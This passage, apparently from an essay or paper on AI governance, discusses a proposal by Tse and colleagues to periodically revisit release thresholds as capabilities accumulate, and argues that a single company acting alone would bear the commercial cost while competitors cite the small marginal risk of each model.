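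Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically check whether the cumulative growth in capabilities should change the threshold for release. This would help only if developers acted on it together. A company that stopped releasing models because the total risk had grown too high would bear the commercial cost alone, while its competitors could keep pointing out that each of their models added very little risk.
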